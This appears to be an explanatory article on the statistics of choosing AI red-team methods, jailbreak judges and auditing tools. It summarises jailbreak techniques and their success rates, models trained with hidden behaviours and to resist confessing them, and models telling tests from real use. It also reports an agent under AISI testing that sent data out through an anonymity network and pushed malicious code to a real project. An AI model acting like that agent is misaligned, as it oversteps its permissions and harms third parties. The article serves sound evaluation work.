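# Choosing AI safety evaluators and red-team methods on past results: luck, overfitting and small samples

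## What is being chosen, and what a good record can mean

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find harmful behaviour before criminals exploit it or users encounter it by accident. The attacker may be a person typing prompts, a program that writes and refines thousands of prompts, or another AI model. Red teaming is part of AI evaluation, in which testers measure what a system can do (such as break into a computer network or help with a biological weapon) and how it tends to behave (such as whether it lies, flatters, or takes actions nobody asked for). Developers use the findings to help decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add.

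Past results are the natural basis for choosing who does this testing and with what tools. But the records are usually short and noisy, and a good record can arise in several ways, only one of which is a reason to expect more good results.

### The candidates

A candidate is any option that a team chooses or rejects based on its record. One kind is a red-team method, a manual or automated procedure for trying to make a system behave harmfully so that developers can fix the fault. It is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compared language models running an automated penetration tester, a program that breaks into computers with the owner's consent, in 400 runs against a single target. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite broke the target completely in 85% of its runs and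 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 56%. GPT-4o-mini may still be the better choice for a team that wants to see as many weak points as possible, because it took 98 different attack paths in 100 runs.

Every success rate depends on a judge, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure, and teams choose judges on their past results too. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the human scores with those of 11 language models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same ordering as the humans), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75.

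Auditing tools help an investigator uncover behaviour that a model conceals. To compare them, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with a hidden behaviour such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. They then had an AI investigator examine every model 16 times with each of 13 tool set-ups. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model writes many openings for the target to continue.

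A safety fix is a change, usually extra training, meant to remove a bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented and tested fixes for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents posted their scores to a leaderboard. The winning score was the best of roughly 150, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner call it "biased upwards".

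People are also chosen on past results. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held one with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the ten best performers won fast-tracked job interviews at both organisations. According to Gray Swan, the top five had each scored exactly 924 unique breaks, the contest's unit of success, so speed decided their order. Outside organisations have the fewest past results to judge them by. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company, with employee-like access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the partnership as the first of its kind, which means no firm had a record in that job.

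### Ten methods, twenty runs each

In this example, a safety team is a few weeks from the release of a new model. It has ten red-team methods and time to use only one thoroughly. For each method, the team has the results of 20 past runs. A run is one complete execution of the method, including any random search, and ends in success or failure. We assume for now that all ten records come from the same kind of test with the same judge, which is a large assumption in practice.

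Testers often work in a hurry, so twenty runs may be all they have time for. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release.

A team that picks the method with the most successes is relying on observed rates, meaning successes divided by runs. It wants to know the true rate, which is the rate a method would show over unlimited runs on the kind of case it will face. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with two imaginary methods that score 65% and 40%. The comparison is sound as a description of those particular attacks. Calling the first method better is a further claim, because it generalises from those attacks to ones that have not happened yet, much as a drug trial generalises from its participants to future patients.

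The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically strays from the true one. For a true rate p and n independent runs,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 20, the value under the square root is 0.21 / 20 = 0.0105, so the standard error is 0.102, or about 10 percentage points. A method with a true rate of 30% will succeed 6 times in 20 on average, but 4 or 8 successes would be unsurprising, and about one time in nine it will succeed 9 or more times. If two methods both have a true rate of 30%, the gap between their observed rates has a standard error of about 14.5 points, because both rates are noisy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Finding the range of true rates consistent with a record is a separate calculation, which needs some care when there are few runs.

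That formula assumes the prompts are independent. If the 20 prompts are four prompts in five wordings each, the record holds less information than its length suggests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics questions generated from templates. When the questions were concentrated in fewer templates, the true spread of scores tripled, but the simple formula's margin of uncertainty stayed about 13.5 percentage points wide.

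### Four explanations of a good score

The top method on the team's list may owe its score to any of four things, or to several at once. It may have skill, meaning that it draws out failures at a higher rate than its rivals on the kind of case the team will test next. It may have had luck. It may fit the particular tests in its record because someone tuned it on them or on very similar ones. Or it may have been scored on a target that has since changed.

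A method's measured score is its true rate plus an element of chance, so when a team ranks ten methods by score, the ones at the top have, on average, had good luck. That luck doesn't carry over to the next test, so their scores tend to drop back toward the group average even though the methods haven't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton described it more than a century ago, after he noticed that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Implementation Science Workshop* gives the example of an athlete who appears on a magazine cover after a great start to the season and then has a worse few games.

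How far top scores fall on a second test depends on how much of the spread between candidates reflects real differences. *Regressive research*, a paper on experiments in psychology, takes the extreme case of a test no better than a coin toss. The people it picks out as exceptional are average, and their scores fall all the way back to the average on a second test. A test with no noise would produce no fall, and rankings of language models lie between these extremes. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on one half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Averaged across benchmarks, the leader's score on the half used for ranking was off by 2.38 percentage points. SWE-bench Verified, one of those benchmarks, has 500 tasks, so a team with only 20 runs per method should expect a bigger drop from its winner.

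The lowest scores on the list rise for the same reason, which can make a useless safety fix look effective. If someone picks the behaviours on which a model scored worst, applies a fix that does nothing and retests only those behaviours, the scores will probably improve. A comparison group of equally bad scores with no fix would show the same improvement.

Consistent results over a few trials are only weak evidence against luck. Suppose the ten methods are equally good and the team tests each one three times. Each has a one in eight chance of finishing in the top half every time, so on average slightly more than one of the ten will look consistently good by chance. A candidate can also be consistently wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when Gupta and colleagues had it judge the same transcript repeatedly, but this doesn't show that its scores match those of careful humans,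 which is what a team choosing a judge needs.

### What would expose each one

Repeating a test reveals only some of the luck in its results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Data noise comes from which of many equally good questions the test happens to include. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If neither model ever changes an answer, repeating the test will produce the same two-question lead every time, but a fresh set of 100 questions would typically shift either score by about 5.

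Re-running a method on its old items (an item is one test case, such as a prompt or a task) averages out chance variation between runs, but not the luck in which items were drawn. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, the notice that announced the publication. A team choosing a red-team method for a new release nearly always wants to know how it performs on the wider population.

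Re-running old items also fails to reveal overfitting, which means doing well on the tests used to build or choose a method because of features that new cases do not share. A method tuned to 20 prompts will continue to succeed on them however often the team repeats them. Exposing overfitting takes new items, ideally a held-out test, meaning cases that nobody who builds, tunes or selects the candidates sees until the choice is made. Chen and colleagues withheld one such benchmark from their AI agents for each failure. They also found that fixes the agents had optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise, so the agents normally had to improve on three to five at once.

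A candidate can fit its tests without anyone cheating. Gupta and colleagues refined their judging prompts on the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they say this is probably part of why those two models ranked highest. The 40 hand-labelled transcripts came after the prompts were final, but the prompts already suited two of the eleven candidates. A buyer using different prompts might get a different ranking.

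A long, accurate record can still mislead if the models being tested have changed. CPO Magazine reports that AISI had for some time given models open internet access during security tests, and judged the risk acceptable because earlier models had never used the access to attempt real attacks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff then found that the agent being tested had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project, according to AISI.

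The same thing happens to tools. In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, every main target started from the same base model and had one of the same 14 behaviours, and only the training differed. The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On these targets, 9 of 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A change in training, which a developer may make between any two releases, removed most of a 22-point lead. Individual attacks also often fail on other models. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the share that work on other models at 15 to 50%.

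Only a run against the current target can show whether a method's past results still hold. If the old version is still available, the team should run the method on both. A drop on the new version alone points to a changed target, while a drop on both points to luck or overfitting. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even a fresh test on the current model may miss what it does after release.

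Skill has no test of its own. The case for it grows as a score survives the checks that would have exposed the other explanations:

| Main reason for the good score | New runs, same items, old target | New items, old target | New items, current target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill that carries over | holds | holds | holds |
| Luck in the runs | falls | falls | falls |
| Luck in the draw of items | holds | falls | falls |
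| Fit to the tests | holds | falls | falls |
| Target has changed | holds | holds | falls |

Scores fall on retest only on average. At a true rate of 30%, a retest of 20 runs has the same 10-point standard error as the original record, so a method that scored high by luck can do so again, and a good method can score low. Luck and overfitting to the tests can both produce a drop on retest, and they differ mainly in the size of the drop. A drop far larger than the standard error can explain is hard to attribute to luck.

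## Making past results comparable before ranking anyone

The ten methods in the safety team's example were all given the same kind of test and scored by the same judge. That is rare with real records, which come from different papers, contractors and years. The term "attack success rate" also refers to several different calculations.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) on three small open models. One of them translates the request into a less widely used language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It ranked first of the eight, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge was a program that looks for refusal phrases, and last, with 2.7%, when the judge was a language model with written criteria. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found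 that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a method has a definite true rate only once someone has specified what counts as success, what kinds of request the attacker has in mind, and what conditions the attacker works under, such as the number of tries. Two attack success rates are then comparable if it makes sense to compare their true rates (conceptual coherence) and each attack success rate accurately measures its own true rate (measurement validity).

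Their comparison with a drug trial shows the difference between coherence and validity. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment were alive after two years, and 40% of those on the standard treatment were alive after three. Comparing these numbers is incoherent because they measure survival over different periods, and a bigger trial would not fix that. If the hospital had instead tracked both groups over the same period but missed more deaths in one, the comparison would be coherent but the measurement would be invalid.

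Results don't always have to come from identical procedures to be comparable. For example, a company measuring toxic speech in Canada needs different tests for English and French, but both tests must use the same definition of toxic speech. Using identical procedures also doesn't guarantee that results are comparable, because a judge can make more mistakes on one method's outputs than on another's.

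### Attempts per item

The number of attempts allowed per item can move a success rate further than a change of method. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.1 and K = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. Using the same method, a team that tries each item once will report a success rate of about 10%, while a team that tries each item ten times and counts any success will report about 65%. Over 20 items, that is about 2 successes versus 13.

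Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison. A method called Generation Exploitation scored 89%, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of odd characters to add to the request. Generation Exploitation had drawn 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG had drawn one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

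Repetition alone can get a model to comply with harmful requests. Sending unmodified harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random, produced at least one success on 83% of requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best one reached 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should beat the plain request with 50 tries before anyone credits its success to skill.

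Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at an ordinary level of randomness. Llama 2 refused all 50 of their unmodified requests when asked once. When they tried each request 100 times, the language-model judge counted a success on 50% of the requests, and the search for refusal phrases counted one on 100%. Their informal reading of the answers gave about 42%.

Using the formula backwards, to turn a ten-attempt rate into a one-attempt rate, works only if every item is equally hard. If one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, the one-attempt rate is again 10%, but the ten-attempt rate is also 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When they made Llama 2's answers more random, its one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries kept climbing because more requests had acquired a small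 chance of success. Converting between the two rates therefore requires a log of the individual attempts, which lets a team count just the first attempt for every method.

Methods can also differ in effort when they make the same number of attempts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that GCG at its default settings passes text through the model 256,000 times for each request, then produces a single response for the judge. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, needs at most 60 responses from the target. Beyer and colleagues advise fixing either the budget or the success rate and comparing methods on the other.

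The budget given to each method can change which one ranks first. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a method that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 64% to 32%. When they limited each method to five responses, the story method won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

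### Best, average or any

Many red-team methods come in variants, such as several wordings of one template, and papers differ in how they combine the variants' results. Suppose a team tries three wordings on the same ten items. The first works on five items, the second on three others and the third on one more. The average success rate across the wordings is 30%, the best wording's rate is 50%, and at least one wording works on 90% of the items.

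All three figures are legitimate for different purposes. The 90% describes an attacker who can try every wording, and the 50% describes one who must settle on a single wording (though it is also biased upwards if that wording was chosen using the same ten items). A figure's label may not show which one it is. Chouldechova and colleagues note that "Top-1" means the any-wording figure in one well-known jailbreak paper and the best-wording figure in another. They also found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, so a team may have to ask the developers.

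### Items and target settings

Some test sets contain requests that are hardly harmful. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but 31% to 52% of them succeeded without a jailbreak, depending on the model. One asked for an explanation of how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy and judged that complying would be a clear violation for one, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. A method tested on requests like these has an advantage over one tested on requests for malware.

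Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same problem. A method may score 70% on hate speech and 40% on cybercrime because whoever wrote the cybercrime items made them harder. The difference means little unless both sets are samples of what real users ask.

Tests of the same model can also use different settings. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in six set-ups that a researcher might reasonably choose. The success rate was 47% with no system message (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation) and 85% with a popular software library's default formatting. Among the five set-ups that had a system message, it ranged from 71% to 85%. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision, which saves memory, lowered the rate from 77% to 71%. A team with 20 runs per method could easily mistake a 14-point gap caused by different set-ups for a difference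 in skill between the methods.

### Eight judges on the same outputs

Teams often reuse a judge from earlier work. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five wrote their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or let the judge model decide what counted as harm.

They then applied eight judges drawn from these papers to the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, both on the same 520 Llama 3 responses. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them failed attacks, so the differences in measured rates came entirely from the other 112.

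Two of the judges gave opposite results for which model was easier to attack. The classifier from HarmBench, a public red-teaming benchmark, counted 4.4% of Llama 2's responses and 1.9% of Llama 3's as successful attacks. OpenAI's Moderation tool counted 3.5% and 7.7%. The rates from hand labels were 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each of the other six judges, the two models' rates were also within one percentage point of each other.

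The two judges made different errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 real successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the hand labels did not count as successes, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool checks the response without the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can trigger it.

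The study's main weakness is that one person, the first author, assigned all the hand labels, using rules he or she wrote after a pilot round, so nobody knows how often a second careful reader would have disagreed. With only 48 labelled successes, changing a few labels would noticeably alter each judge's miss rate. Wan and colleagues call the labels a reference point rather than the truth, and note that an annotator who can tell whether code would work may not know whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

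The study also covers only two older models and English requests from one dataset, and four of the eight judges are the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions. The reversal is less certain than it looks because only OpenAI's gap remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The range from 1.9% to 7.7% is more reliable, since it compares the judges with one another and doesn't depend on the hand labels.

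Some differences were large enough to hold under all of these judges. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the model's internals to remove its tendency to refuse, and it scored at least 58 points higher than GCG under all eight judges. When methods are only a few points apart, the choice of judge may determine which one ranks higher.

A judge that gives graded scores also needs a cutoff for what counts as a success. One of the eight judges rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting every rating of 3 or more as a success gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. For another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, changing the cutoff barely changed the success rate because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 10.

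### Choosing a judge

How often a judge agrees with careful humans is a poor measure of its accuracy when successes are rare. A program that always answered "failure" would have agreed with 95% of Wan and colleagues' hand labels. A judge can also get the total right while mislabeling individual cases. The judge with the 1-to-5 scale counted 48 successes, the same number as the human, but it missed 16 real successes and counted 16 failures as successes.

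So misses and false alarms need separate counts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports both, on the grounds that false alarms directly inflate the attack success rate while misses show how many real jailbreaks the judge fails to recognise. The calculation needs a sample of outputs that both a human and the judge have labelled, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a calibration set. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) defines the two rates as follows:

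- True-positive rate (TPR) = real successes that the judge flags / all real successes
- False-positive rate (FPR) = real failures that the judge flags / all real failures

The miss rate is 1 − TPR. If the true success rate is p, the judge will on average report

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can report different attack success rates for two systems whose true rates are the same. In their example, attacks succeed on each system exactly half the time, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet it reports success rates of 46% for system A and 60% for system B. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A, against 0.90 and 0.30 on B. The judge is more likely to count an attack on B as a success, whether or not it worked, and this difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

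Anyone who knows the two rates can undo the error by rearranging the formula:

p = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. The correction needs separate error rates for each system. If the team pooled its labelled outputs and used the average rates, 0.83 and 0.23, for both, the corrected figures would be 38% and 62%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that sharing one set of error rates across models needs a justification. It also warns that when two candidates are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one first. If the TPR is only slightly above the FPR, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies every error in the estimates.

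An automated judge can be much less accurate on some kinds of jailbreak than on others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judge against 600 human labels and found 89.0% agreement. The judge missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a method that specialises in biology would look weaker than it is. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges over more than five million outputs and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models.

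Papers on judges often report precision and recall instead. Recall is another name for the TPR, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real successes. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the judge's count of successes to the true count. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled outputs. A purpose-built classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it counted about 17% too many successes. Three general chat models acting as judges had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65, and the worst would have reported fewer than 8 successes for every 100 real ones.

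False alarms distort results most when a method gets many attempts, as Beyer and colleagues point out. Suppose a judge has a 3% false-alarm rate and the model refuses everything. If the errors are independent, 50 attempts per item will produce at least one false alarm on 78% of items (1 − 0.97^50). Errors on similar responses are probably correlated, which would lower the figure, but hand-checking the claimed successes is still worth the time for any method that relies on many attempts.

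Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. That is manageable, but if a tenth of the outputs are real successes, only about ten of the 100 can be used to measure how often successes are missed. A team can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, as long as it weights the two groups by their true sizes when it computes the error rates.

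The labelled sample should also be separate from the one used to tune the judge. *ObjexMT* (2025), however, tried a range of cutoffs on 300 labelled items, kept the one that scored best and reported its accuracy on the same items. With a single cutoff and 300 items, this probably inflates the reported accuracy only slightly. The inflation grows when someone has also rewritten the judge's instructions a dozen times to fix mistakes on that sample.

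A model that helped write an attack is a poor choice for judging it. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that the language model they used as a judge also wrote the prompts for one of their eight attacks, which uses persuasion. That attack came first under this judge, with 52.7%, but scored 6.7% under a separately trained classifier. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from bias towards the judge's own prompts, but a team could avoid that bias by using an unrelated judge.

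### Planted faults as known answers

Auditing tools are harder to judge, because nobody knows for certain what hidden behaviours an ordinary model has. Researchers can train a known hidden behaviour, called a planted fault, into a model and then check whether a tester finds it.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours. It combines 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then submits ten guesses. Another language model judges whether any of the ten matches the planted behaviour, and one match counts as a success. Results for a rival tool whose user gets only one guess would therefore need a separate column.

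| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues raw text, with a second model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the target must continue an answer already begun, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
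| Honesty steering: altering the target's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The investigator model matters as much as the technique. When the investigator had to operate the same three techniques itself, success rates were between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. A tool's record therefore reflects both the tool and the investigator using it, and a team with a different investigator might get a different ranking.

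The 56 models also amount to fewer than 56 independent tests, because each behaviour appears in four of them. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but another, agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 17. If the behaviour entirely determined the result, the 56 models would provide no more information than 14, however many times the investigator examined each one. The effective number is between 14 and 56, and any margin of error should treat the four models that share a behaviour as a cluster.

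The choice of behaviours also affects the ranking. Petri's transcripts did worse than plain chat overall, but the investigator using them caught the undue agreement in 41 of 64 runs. A benchmark with more behaviours of that kind might have put Petri ahead.

Models with planted faults also need checking, because if a model rarely shows its fault, a tool that finds nothing may be correct. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the one behind the results above. Only 7 showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 of their main models show their behaviour more strongly than the untrained original, but this is a weaker test.

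### What must match before ranking

Before a team puts two records in one list, it should be able to give the same answer for both on each of these points:

- What counts as a success, in words, and for what kind of request or fault?
- Which items did each method face, or which common pool did they come from?
- How many attempts did each item allow, when did the method stop, and how much computation went into an attempt?
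- Does the rate count the first attempt, any attempt, the average variant or the best one?
- Which version of the target was it, with what system message, formatting and randomness?
- Which judge scored the outputs, with what instructions and cutoff, and what are its misses and false alarms on each method's outputs?
- For planted faults, were the models, the investigator and the number of guesses the same, and did someone confirm that the faults show?

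If the outputs still exist, a team can fix many mismatches with little effort by rescoring everything with one judge and counting only first attempts. Otherwise, it will have to rerun the methods or leave them unranked.

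## How much a handful of runs can show

Two records that match on every point in that list can still differ by luck alone. The standard error shows how far a score typically differs from a known true rate, but a team knows the score and wants the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced it. The usual way of computing that range is unreliable when the record is short.

### Why the usual interval fails

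The usual 95% confidence interval is the observed rate, p̂, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

If a method succeeds in 5 of 5 runs, the observed success rate p̂ is 1, the value under the square root in the interval formula is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This interval wrongly rules out any chance of failure. A method with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all five runs about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would do so about one time in 32.

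The formula uses the observed rate to estimate its own uncertainty, so an extreme score also looks precise. It also relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The bell curve fits badly when there are few results or when rates are near 0% or 100%. With 20 runs, for example, the interval extends below 0% if there are one, two or three successes.

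Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* that the usual confidence interval, based on the central limit theorem, can fail on a small test. On a public test of tool use with 20 questions, the intervals for GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B either extended beyond the possible range of scores or had zero width.

### Three intervals for short records

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from the true rate being considered instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, solving for those rates gives

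centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

For 5 successes in 5 runs, it runs from 57% to 100%.

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is calculated from the binomial distribution itself, not a bell-curve approximation. Its lower end is the true success rate that would produce a record this good or better 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate that would produce a record this bad or worse 2.5% of the time. For 5 successes in 5 runs, the lower end is 48%, the solution to p⁵ = 0.025. The upper end is 100%, because no record of five runs could be better.

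The third option is a Bayesian interval. It starts from a prior, which is how likely each possible true rate was considered before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, then after s successes in n runs the true rate follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 5 successes in 5 runs, it runs from 54% to nearly 100%. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior is reasonable.

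| Record | Usual | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0% to 45% | 2% to 41% |
| 6 of 20 | 10% to 50% | 15% to 52% | 12% to 54% | 15% to 52% |

A method with 6 successes in 20 runs could therefore plausibly have a true rate of 15% or of 50%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests whose true rates they knew to see how often each interval contained the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). In the smaller sets, the usual interval and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, contained the true rate much less often than they should have. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size.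 The exact interval is wider than necessary, so it contained the true rate more often than its stated level. By 100 questions, all the methods were close to the stated level.

For example, if the true rate is 10% and there are ten runs, the usual "95%" interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time. This is mainly because about a third of such sets of runs have no successes, which gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain the true rate 93% of the time, and the exact interval 99%.

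The main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because it drew true rates from the same flat distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals for small samples became too wide, which is safer than being too narrow. They recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. The free Python library SciPy computes either one in a line or two of code.

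### Six completions against three

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The first observed rate is twice the second, but their Wilson intervals, 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, mostly overlap.

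Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the comparison needs its own test. If the two models were equally good and the nine completions fell at random among the twenty attempts, one model would lead by three or more 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). Mythos Preview would have needed 9 completions against GPT-5.5's 3 for this probability to drop below the conventional 5%.

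A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the models are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference (by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals) runs from 12 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 points in Mythos Preview's. Bowyer and colleagues also point out that Fisher's test is too cautious on small samples. A Bayesian calculation with flat priors gives a probability of about 90% that Mythos Preview has the higher true rate. This is compatible with the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good given the results.

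How much evidence a team needs depends on what it is deciding. These runs are enough to favor Mythos Preview if the team must choose one of the two models for an attack like this at the same cost, but it would need more evidence to publish the claim that Mythos Preview is better at such attacks. The runs also show that both models can complete this attack, since a single genuine completion is enough to prove that.

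The same caution applies to claims of progress over time. According to AISI, an earlier version of Mythos Preview had also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so comparing it with the new version gives the same p-value of 0.37. AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before the new version did, in 3 of 10 attempts.

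Counting only full completions also discards information, because an attempt that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 2. The earlier version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and comparing such averages can distinguish two models with fewer attempts. There are still only ten observations, though. The 320 steps are far from independent, because an attempt that fails early never reaches the later steps.

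All of these intervals describe further attempts on the same simulated network, with the same limit on computation. They don't show how the two models would compare on a different network, because all ten attempts used this one.

### Where the variation comes from

A red-team score varies with the test items, the target's answers to each item, the method's random search and the judge's decisions. Each of these has to be repeated separately for its chance variation to average out.

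The target's answers vary even when nothing else changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (language models that edit and test software by themselves) ten times each on the same 500 tasks, using three open models in several set-ups. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, as much as many of the improvements that papers announce. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. With 20 tasks, the same noise would give a standard deviation five times as large, or about 3.5 to 9 points.

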